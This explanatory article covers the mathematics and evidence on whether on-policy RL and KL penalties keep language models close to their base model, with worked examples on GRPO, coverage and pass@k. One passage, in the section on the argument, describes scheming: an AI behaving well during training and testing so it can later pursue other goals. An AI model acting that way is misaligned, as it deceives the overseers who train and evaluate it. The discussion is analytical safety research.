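# How on-policy sampling and KL proximity keep RL-trained language models near their base model

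## What does it mean to say that RL keeps a language model near its base?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when the model already writes fluent text and solves many problems. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that RL changes a language model less than its results suggest. They say the trained model stays statistically close to the base model, and most of the gain comes from producing existing behaviours more often. Some also conclude that RL cannot create a new learning algorithm inside the model.

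### Sample, score, update

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates a whole response by drawing one token, appending it to the text and repeating. RL researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over outputs given an input.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, breaks the later stages of training into three repeating steps: draw a context, get a signal about what should follow it, and adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) in response. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, follows the same steps. Its contexts come from an enormous body of existing text, the signal is the token that actually came next, and the update raises that token's probability. Predicting text well takes more than repeating stock phrases. In an example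 from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model can reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has some version of the multiplication algorithm.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same update as pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. A purely pretrained model may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). After SFT, it answers "Paris".

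In RL, the model trains on text it writes itself. The current policy writes several complete attempts at each prompt, called rollouts, and a scoring procedure grades them. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which an automatic verifier gives 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The update makes the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable (the next section gives the formula). The updated policy then writes new rollouts, and the process repeats. Training is on-policy when it uses samples from the current policy.

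GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, turns rewards into updates by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25, so the correct rollouts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal.

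SFT can teach a model strategies from its demonstrations, including ones it would rarely have produced on its own. RL has no demonstrations to copy, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the policy can find a strategy by chance that appears in no demonstration, and the update reinforces it if it scores better. Rejection fine-tuning combines the two methods. Developers sample from the model, keep the successful outputs and run SFT on those alone.

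Usage of the term "base model" varies. Marks and colleagues reserve it for a model that has only been pretrained. For comparing a model before and after RL, it is more useful to apply the term to the model at the start of RL. Yue and colleagues, for instance, start from purely pretrained models in mathematics but from instruction-tuned ones in coding. What is "already in the base" can therefore include the effects of a good deal of earlier fine-tuning.

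### Distance between two policies

"Near" usually means near in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, with *y* ranging over the possible responses, it comes in two directions:

KL(trained || base) = Σ trained(*y*) × ln [trained(*y*) / base(*y*)]

KL(base || trained) = Σ base(*y*) × ln [base(*y*) / trained(*y*)]

The first is the reverse KL, which averages over what the trained model produces. The second is the forward KL, which averages over what the base model produces. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Both are zero when the distributions match, and otherwise they generally disagree, sometimes badly. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B:

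| Base model (A, B) | Trained model (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |

The reverse KL is larger in the top row, where training has made a rare response common. The forward KL is larger in the bottom row, where training has nearly eliminated a common response. If the trained model in the bottom row stopped producing B altogether, the forward KL would become infinite, while the reverse KL would only reach 0.69. So a small reverse KL limits how often a model can produce responses that its base hardly ever produced, but the model can still lose responses that its base produced often.

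Some developers use a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the reverse KL from the reward. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objective as expected reward minus 1/η times the divergence from the base, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The penalty measures divergence from a reference policy, which is often the base model, though developers can replace it with a more recent policy during training.

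A KL figure means little unless we know whether it is measured per token or per response, because divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand-token response. KL is also an average over outputs, so it can hide large changes in a minority of them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the size of these changes. Applied to a base and a trained model, the bound allows a forward KL of 2 nats per response even when training has made responses that make up about a third of the base's output a thousand times rarer.

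### Coverage and pass@k

RL learns from samples, so a good response helps only if the policy samples it. Coverage is how readily the policy does so. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues define it as one divided by the probability of an optimal response, which is the expected number of attempts needed to get one. They then average over prompts, and a lower number means better coverage. The hardest prompts heavily affect this average. For example, if a model succeeds half the time on one problem and one time in a hundred on another, the values are 2 and 100, and the mean is 51.

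Researchers estimate this probability by sampling, because they can't read it directly from the model. The usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A success rate of one in a thousand gives a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%.

Plugging a measured success rate into that expression gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The standard estimator draws *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes

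pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that a random handful of *k* from the *n* samples contains only failures. With ten samples, one of them correct, pass@5 comes out at 0.5; the naive formula gives 0.41.

*TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k at large *k* as a practical measure of coverage, and notes that when *k* is about the size of the RL sampling budget, it also measures how often training will sample at least one rewarded response. But a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so it would pass at an astronomically large *k*, as would random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also warn that in mathematics a wrong chain of reasoning can reach the right answer. A claim that the base model can already solve a problem should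 therefore state the number of attempts.

### Learning without changing the weights

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its input, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists a dozen made-up words, each sorted into one of two groups by an unstated rule, a capable model will often sort a thirteenth correctly. Lambert dates the wide use of in-context learning to the release of GPT-3 in 2020, when prompting with a few examples became a common way to adapt one model to many tasks.

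In-context learning describes how a model performs. One mechanism that could produce that performance is a learned learner, which is a learning procedure that training has built into the network and that runs in its activations, the temporary values the network computes as it reads. The training algorithm that engineers write changes the weights slowly, over many batches, while a learned learner works within a single input and leaves them unchanged. An RL-made learned learner would be one that RL added and the base model lacked.

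### The argument

The case against such a thing runs as follows.

1. RL updates a model using only outputs that the current policy samples.
2. RL therefore never directly reinforces a behaviour that the policy never samples.
3. KL penalties, clipping and small steps keep each new policy near the last.
4. Pretrained models already learn in context.
5. So RL reweights existing learning procedures and does not build a new one.

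The first premise is close to a definition of on-policy RL. The only exception is that many implementations take several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the later updates use samples from a slightly older version of the model.

Premise 2 depends on the word "directly". Huang and colleagues point out that with a reward of 0 or 1, the simplest policy-gradient estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Yue and colleagues add that this problem is likely to be severe in language, because there are so many possible responses that RL from a random start would almost never receive a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible text more likely to be sampled, but it also makes the policy unlikely to explore beyond what it learned in pretraining. However, all prompts share one set of weights, and *TailSFT* acknowledges that success on easier prompts may carry over to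 harder ones. An update can therefore raise the probability of a behaviour that has never been scored. Coverage also changes during training, so a response that the policy is very unlikely to sample at the first step may become likely enough to sample by the thousandth.

The clipping in premise 3 comes from the PPO algorithm. It removes the incentive to move the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the batch outside a narrow band. With a band of 20%, if a token starts at 10%, the batch gives no incentive to raise it above 12%. This encourages the policy to stay near its immediate predecessor, which is a much weaker restraint than staying near the base. A token that starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with every batch passes 50% after 22 batches. Of the three restraints in the premise, only a KL penalty with a fixed reference pulls the policy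 back towards its starting point.

Most of the difficulty is in the step to 5. Premises 1 to 3 are about which outputs RL can score and how fast their probabilities can change, while the conclusion is about the procedures inside the model that produce those outputs. An update reinforces a rollout by changing weights, and the premises don't establish that the easiest change always strengthens an old procedure rather than building a new one that produces the same text more reliably. Premise 4 doesn't establish this either, since a model can have some learning procedures without having every one that a reward might favour. The premises do support a presumption that RL will strengthen an existing procedure if it already produces rewarded outputs fairly often, because that is an easy way to get more of them.

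The question matters to people who worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue some other goal later. A learner that RL built from scratch could pursue goals that didn't come from pretraining, whereas a model that RL only reweighted inherits what the base model has, which comes largely from human writing. Marks and colleagues expect that the less a model learns during RL, the more its agency comes from the characters it learned to simulate in pretraining, which researchers can study with tools and intuitions they already have. They also point out that networks trained by RL alone, such as those that mastered Go without human games, have agency that doesn't come from human characters. Human writing includes plenty of deceivers, some of them fictional AIs, so inheriting from it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it does narrow down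 where bad behaviour could come from.

### Cannot, or tends not to

People often switch between a strong and a weak version of the conclusion. The strong version is that on-policy RL cannot put a new learned learner into a language model, which one clear counterexample would refute. The weak version is that on-policy RL tends not to do so under the training that developers actually run. Whether the weak version holds depends on how much RL they use, how rich the reward is, how good the coverage is, and how tightly training keeps the model near its base.

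The premises don't establish the strong claim, and several writers who accept much of the argument don't make it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when the KL constraint is strong, RL mainly reweights what the base model can already produce, but it treats training that interacts with an environment as a different case. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) agrees that behaviours with negligible initial probability are hard to reinforce, but argues that a correct and sufficiently dense reward, one that gives credit for partial progress, can teach them. Lambert thinks the view that post-training draws out existing ability is likely to hold only for lighter training recipes, and leading developers have been rapidly increasing the compute they spend on RL.

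Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, defends something close to the weak claim with an invented example in which imitation of human text raises the chance of completing a task from almost nothing to 0.1%, and RL raises it from there to 90%. Measured as selection among possible outputs, imitation has contributed about 322 bits and RL about 10, even though RL makes the model useful. A commenter on the post replied that bits are the wrong measure, because most of the information in a model is facts about the world, while a learning algorithm is short (the commenter estimated 500 lines of Python for a full RL training script), and so, perhaps, is a goal. Byrnes answered that pretraining supplies goal-like patterns too. For example, a model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has the beginnings of goal-seeking once it can use tools.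 Still, the commenter's point shows that a change that is small in bits may be important, since ten bits could be enough to favour a different learner if the base model already contains most of its parts.

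## How does on-policy sampling limit what training can reinforce?

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change a model's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. We can calculate that direction exactly for a policy with only a few actions, and the result shows why rare behaviours are hard to reinforce.

### The gradient for a few actions

Give each action *i* an adjustable score θᵢ, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

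πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If action *i* earns reward rᵢ, the policy's average reward is J = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ. A small increase in θᵢ raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The other actions together contribute J − πᵢrᵢ to the average, so the effect on J is

∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)rᵢ − πᵢ(J − πᵢrᵢ) = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Each logit moves by the action's probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward beats the average. A learning rate scales the whole step. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse training with exactly this update. Here it is for three actions, with J = 0.10:

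| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.090 |
| B | 0.08 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.072 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.018 |

B and C are equally good, but B is four times as probable, so its logit rises four times as fast and the gap between them grows. If C's probability were one in a million, its logit would rise by less than a millionth.

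A policy can therefore have a tiny gradient, and seem to have almost finished learning, when its expected reward could still rise a lot. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the best of three actions has a reward of 5 and the other two have a reward of 4. If the policy chooses the best action with probability 0.002, its expected reward is about 1 below the maximum, but the length of its gradient is under 0.003.

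The formula averages over every action, but a language model has too many possible responses for that, so training uses a sample. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, models this by replacing each action's probability with its share of the sampled group, and J with the group's mean reward. C is absent from 85% of groups of eight, and its logit doesn't change in those cases. If a group contains one C and seven As, C's logit rises by 0.109, six times the exact value. Over many groups, the average change is proportional to the exact gradient, but a run that is too short may never include a sample of C.

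### Groups without a success

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gets a signal only from groups that mix right and wrong answers. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *g* rollouts is all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*g* and all right with probability *p*^*g*. With groups of eight, 99% are mixed at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 10%, and under 8% at 1%. At 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups contain a success, so it takes roughly 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one with any signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point.

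GRPO gives a rare success a large weight when one is sampled. The advantages in a group sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, so one success among seven failures gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. In a group of 64, a lone success would get +7.9. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes this as a disproportionately high gradient weight that depends on the group's mix of right and wrong answers. The extra weight offsets some of the disadvantage of being rare, but only for a response that the policy has sampled.

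On many training problems, the model samples no correct answer. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a four-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on a standard set of mathematics problems, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each. The researchers found that failures due to a cap on response length usually cause little trouble in training, because the model learns to write shorter solutions, but the other failures are a real exploration problem.

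*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several workarounds. One resamples groups whose rewards are all equal, and another predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Both save computing power, but Qu and colleagues point out that they do so by discarding the hardest problems. A third method builds an advantage from the policy's uncertainty at each token. This keeps the weights updating, but uncertainty doesn't indicate which answer is right.

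*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested the role of initial probability by changing it directly. The researchers fine-tuned models to make a particular film quotation more or less likely, then ran RL with a reward for producing it exactly. Models with a raised probability learned quickly, while models with a suppressed one never learned. Among unmodified models, one that produced the line about 3.5% of the time improved rapidly after a 40-step plateau, and a smaller one at about 0.5% failed entirely. Half a percent is still one success in 200 attempts, so the failure at that rate is best read as specific to the training budget, and the smaller model might well have learned with larger groups or a longer run.

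### How the cost grows as coverage falls

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that even a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid those failed samples in the worst case. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between a response's probability under the best policy with a KL penalty and its probability under the base model. If the best policy gives a response half the time and the base model gives it one time in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. Like the measure of coverage in the previous section, it is roughly the number of attempts needed before a high reward appears by chance.

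Their theorem applies to any algorithm that learns about responses by sampling them. Unless the algorithm grades a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, it must sample at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: the coverage coefficient, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²*d*/2). Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, *d* is the number of features that describe a response, and rewards vary by at most 1. The bound depends on β because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the base, which keeps the coverage coefficient small.

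The proof uses a problem in which one high-reward response is hidden among many others. A learner can either try parameter settings until one makes that response likely, which takes exponentially many tries in *d*, or sample from the base model until the response appears. The theorem assumes that the trained policy is the base policy multiplied by an exponential of a linear function of the features, which fits a network where only the last layer is trainable. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning deep networks behaves similarly, but they treat the linear case as a starting point. The bound is a worst case, so it shows that some problems are this hard, but not that typical ones are.

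Coverage limits how efficiently an algorithm can generate answers, but not how many it needs graded. Foster and colleagues discuss an earlier algorithm that explores deliberately and needs only a modest number of graded answers however poor the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm samples many responses from the base model and gets grades only for those that differ enough from earlier ones. The number of grades stays modest, while the number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient. This would be useful when a human expert grades the answers, and less useful when an automatic checker can grade them with almost no effort.

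*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how the number of reward queries needed for training grows with the length of a response. In this model, too, only a final linear layer learns. Each prompt has a single correct response of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *k*, and some setting of the weights scores every correct token above its rivals by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. When α is 1%, 1/α is only 100. But if the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/*k*^*N*, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

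How far RL can efficiently reduce the average error across all prompts depends on how the base model does on its worst ones. Suppose the base has a reasonable chance of answering correctly on 95% of prompts and is guessing on the rest. RL can push the error towards 5% with relatively few queries, but getting below that may take exponentially many. In this theoretical model, better pretraining doesn't create an intermediate stage where the base is above guessing on those last prompts but still needs RL to solve them. The number of labelled examples needed to lift it above guessing is already enough, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary supervised training to solve them.

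In a synthetic test by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu with *N* = 128 and *k* = 32, the base model gave the right answer with probability below 10⁻¹² on 4 of 32 clusters of prompts. After about four million rollouts of outcome-reward training, all four were still near zero, while many clusters with better starting odds had improved. They also compared Qwen3-8B before and after post-training. The post-trained version did better on most of a set of mathematics problems, but both versions scored zero on the hardest ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because they drew only 64 answers per problem, too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand, and because the developer's post-training wasn't a controlled test of RL.

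In their theory, rewarding each step removes the barrier. If a checker confirms after every token that the response is correct so far, the worst-case search falls from about *k*^*N* queries to about *N* × *k*, because the learner can fix one token before looking for the next. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if it clicks at each correct digit, opening it takes at most 40 tries. In the synthetic test, the average probability of a correct answer on the four stuck clusters rose when each step was rewarded.

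In practice, step-by-step rewards are rarely that informative. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small instruction-tuned model to find routes through star-shaped graphs, where ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a centre and only one ends at the target. The starting model earned no reward. They tried scoring each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from before and after it and comparing their success rates, but no continuation ever succeeded, so every step scored zero. They then used a separate model, which could solve about 65% of these graphs, to judge the steps. This produced a non-zero signal about half the time, but the trained model still failed, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the judge's policy was too unlike the learner's.

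Partial credit works better when it doesn't depend on any sample reaching a full solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* rewarded closeness in spelling to a target quotation and, for a competition mathematics problem, used a language-model judge to check for five components of the known solution. The paper found that dense rewards like these can teach behaviours with negligible initial probability, but writing the rewards required already knowing the answer.

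### Three gaps in the strong claim

These results are strong evidence that rare behaviours take a lot of compute to reinforce, but three gaps remain in the argument that on-policy RL cannot produce new ones.

**"Never sampled" means not sampled within the training budget.** Almost no response is strictly impossible, because a softmax over finite logits never gives a probability of zero, as *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes. Mei and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, the best action's probability stays above some positive floor and eventually approaches 1, however small it was at the start. But the guaranteed progress can be very slow. Their bound on the remaining loss is inversely proportional to both the number of steps and the square of that floor, so a floor of one in a thousand multiplies the bound by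 a million. Some samplers also discard all but the most likely tokens, which makes certain responses impossible while that setting is on.

A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model failed in all 128 attempts. When they tested the same model on those problems again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded. The two results are consistent, because a problem with a 0.57% success rate has nearly an even chance of producing 128 failures in a row. Ordinary RL on those problems, with no added help, then raised the success rate to 13.6%.

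**Training on sampled outputs also changes unsampled ones, because the same weights produce both.** In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiments, the starting model earned no reward on ten-path graphs. After RL training only on graphs with five paths of five nodes, the model solved 65% of the ten-path graphs. Training on an equal mixture of the two sizes raised accuracy on the harder graphs to about 85%, using the same RL algorithm that had failed on the hard graphs alone.

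The choice of easy problems mattered a great deal. With graphs of two long paths in the mixture, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five very short paths, it learned to look up the destination in the list of connections, and showed no sign of backtracking on larger graphs. Neither mixture helped with the hard task. The easy problems carried over only when solving them required a search that would also work on the hard ones. (Curricula that build up from short problems apply the same idea, and come up again in a later section.)

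Sharing weights can also do harm. Qu and colleagues found that adding an equal number of easier mathematics problems to their hard set lowered pass@16 on the hard problems from 32.9% to 23.8%. With about a thousand easy problems in the mixture, the success rate per attempt fell from 13.6% to 2.2%. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy RL to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward at the expense of those where it doesn't. When they trained on one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it substantially. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a typical run in which the share of unsolved problems fell at first and then rose, until the model was failing some problems that the base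 model could solve.

The results for graphs and mathematics problems probably differed because graphs of different sizes can share one search procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common. Shared structure also matters in the synthetic test by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu. Its prompts cluster around 32 mutually perpendicular directions, so the model could learn little about one cluster from success on another, beyond the shared rule for how each token depends on the one before. This made transfer hard, and real prompts often have more in common.

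Training changes the distribution from which later responses are sampled. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate two reasons why a model might miss a good response: it may rarely reach a useful partial response, or it may reach one and then rarely choose the right continuation. The two interact because changing the early tokens changes which partial responses later rollouts reach. Suppose a solution needs an unusual opening that the model writes 1% of the time, followed by a key step that it takes 1% of the time after that opening. The whole solution then appears once in 10,000 attempts. If training makes the model write the opening 50% of the time, the solution appears once in 200 attempts, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains it rises from 0.08% to about 4%.

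This requires some reward for the opening before the full solution succeeds, such as partial credit or success on other problems that use the same opening. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies in full even when the learner can sample from updated policies as well as the base, because nothing leads the learner towards the hidden response. Training can also shift the distribution in an unhelpful direction by narrowing the policy's outputs until coverage collapses, as discussed later in relation to where policy gradient settles.

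### Supplying the missing samples

Developers can also intervene to make the policy sample good responses more often. Qu and colleagues first tried to widen exploration by giving the policy a bonus for spreading its probability over more tokens and, separately, by loosening the clipping so that rare successes could change the policy more. Neither method made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable, and both made the model's next-token choices increasingly random. Rewarding the model for at least one success in *k* attempts made matters worse, because that objective still provides no learning signal when every attempt fails.

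They changed the prompt instead. For each hard problem, they took an existing solution, such as one written by a human, and tested openings of evenly spaced lengths. They kept the shortest opening from which the starting model reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening less than a quarter of the solution's length. Half the training prompts contained the problem alone, and the other half added the opening with an instruction to continue from it. The model still wrote all the text that training reinforced, so the method remained on-policy, but the added openings let it start from points it would hardly ever have reached unaided.

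The following results compare this with other uses of the same problems. Results on HMMT, a mathematics competition, show whether the gains extend beyond the training problems.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| RL without guidance | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| RL with guidance on half the prompts | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
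| SFT on complete solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| SFT on the opening plus a successful continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

Guidance added only two percentage points to pass@1 on the hard problems but almost ten to pass@16, which suggests that it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally. It also protected against interference from easy problems. With a thousand of them in the training mixture, pass@1 on the hard set was 14.0% with guidance and 2.2% without. Training the model to imitate complete solutions produced worse results than unguided RL on every measure in the table, and on HMMT the model did worse than before training. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons.

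Qu and colleagues propose that practice with an opening helps the model solve problems without it because reasoning models often restate and recheck earlier steps. A guided rollout therefore contains the model's own version of the ideas in the opening, along with partial solutions closer to the bare problem. Once RL has taught the model to finish from there, an unguided rollout only has to reach somewhere similar. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with guidance than under the normal instruction, but its pass@32 without guidance was lower, as the explanation predicts.

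The method requires a known solution to start from and a model that can follow it. Qu and colleagues expect that on still harder problems, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, a partial solution may not be enough and developers may have to train the model on the missing material directly.

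## What does a KL penalty do, and is it still used?

A KL penalty pulls a policy back towards its starting point. On-policy sampling doesn't do this, although it does limit what RL can reinforce. We can solve for the policy that scores best under a penalty of strength β (1/η in the first section's notation), which shows how much change a given β allows.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, with π as the policy in training and r(*y*) as the reward for response *y*, the objective is

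Σ π(*y*) r(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / base(*y*)]

Because r(*y*) equals β ln exp(r(*y*)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / (base(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence times −β, except that the terms base(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

best(*y*) = base(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

The objective is now β ln Z − β KL(π || best). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals best. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same distribution with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

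With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probabilities for equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their relative frequency doesn't change. If the base model gives one correct answer 8% of the time and another 2%, the best policy still gives the first four times as often as the second. The unpenalised update in the previous section widened gaps like this.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. Training with the penalty is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

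This reading makes the effect of β easy to work out. Suppose the base model shows some behaviour one time in a million, and that behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than anything else. The prior odds against it are about e^13.8 to 1. At β = 0.1, the reward supplies 1/0.1 = 10 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds in favour by about 22,000 and brings the probability to about 2%. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the evidence to 20 nats, which is more than the 13.8 needed to reach even odds. The odds in favour rise by a factor of about 485 million, and the probability is about 99.8%.

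So the penalty discourages change but doesn't forbid it. Only a behaviour with a base probability of exactly zero would be out of reach at every β. These figures describe the optimum, though, and training reaches it only if the policy samples the behaviour, no matter how small β is.

Korbak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the KL penalty, rather than reward maximisation, explains why this kind of fine-tuning works. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. They call this distribution collapse. But developers have since trained strong reasoning models without a penalty, which counts against their argument. Collapse is the end point of unlimited optimisation, and a real run can stop well before it. Also, with a right-or-wrong reward, all correct responses tie for the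 highest score, so maximising reward doesn't require putting all the probability on one of them.

### What a given amount of KL buys

The cheapest way to make an event certain is to remove every response outside it and scale up the rest in proportion. If the event had probability *p*, each remaining response becomes 1/*p* times as likely, so the reverse KL is ln(1/*p*). The price grows slowly as the event gets rarer:

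| Base probability of the event | Price of making it certain | Average per token over 10,000 tokens | β at which a reward advantage of 1 brings it to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.00023 nats | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.00069 nats | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.0014 nats | 0.072 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 nats | 0.0028 nats | 0.036 |

Making a one-in-a-trillion behaviour certain takes only four times as much KL as making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain. In a long response, a KL increase of this size is very hard to see in a per-token average (a later section covers what that means for a model's plans). The penalty subtracts β times the KL from the reward, so at β = 0.001, making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain lowers the reward by about 0.014.

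Another way to judge a KL figure is to compare it with the KL of best-of-*n* sampling, in which a developer draws *n* responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers give the reverse KL of this procedure as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is an upper bound and that the true KL can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when every response is improbable and *n* is small enough that repeats are rare.

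The bound is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 samples, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 12.8 for the best of a million. A million samples would include our one-in-a-million behaviour 63% of the time, and if nothing else affected the reward, the true KL would be about 8.1 nats. Drawing a million samples for each answer is impractical, but a trained policy can have the same output distribution and needs only one sample per answer.

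Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment in which average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, and say that the Bayesian view has yet to explain this. The tilted policy reproduces the pattern in one simple case, when the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ√(2 × KL), so a KL of 2 nats raises it by two standard deviations and a KL of 8 nats raises it by four.

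Training code often only approximates the penalty in the formula. A common version, called K3, divides each sampled token's reference probability by its current probability to get *x*, then adds *x* − ln *x* − 1 to the loss. On average this equals the reverse KL, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its gradient does not equal that of the reverse KL. For a single choice between responses, averaging the K3 gradient over the policy's own samples gives the gradient of the *forward* KL, which penalizes making a rare response common only slightly. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million behaviour would settle near 90% under a forward KL penalty, instead of 2% under reverse KL.

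GRPO can weaken the penalty further because it divides rewards, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight, this division makes the reward about three times as large relative to the penalty. A value of β from a technical report therefore doesn't correspond directly to the figures in the table.

### Three devices that people confuse

Training recipes contain several terms that limit how far a policy moves. Papers sometimes describe them in the same words, but the terms measure movement from different starting points.

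| Device | Starting point for the measurement | Does it pull the policy back towards the base? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty to a fixed reference | The base model, or another fixed model | Yes, if the reference is the base |
| Clipping | The policy that generated the current batch | No |
| Mismatch control | The probabilities under the software that wrote the rollouts | No |

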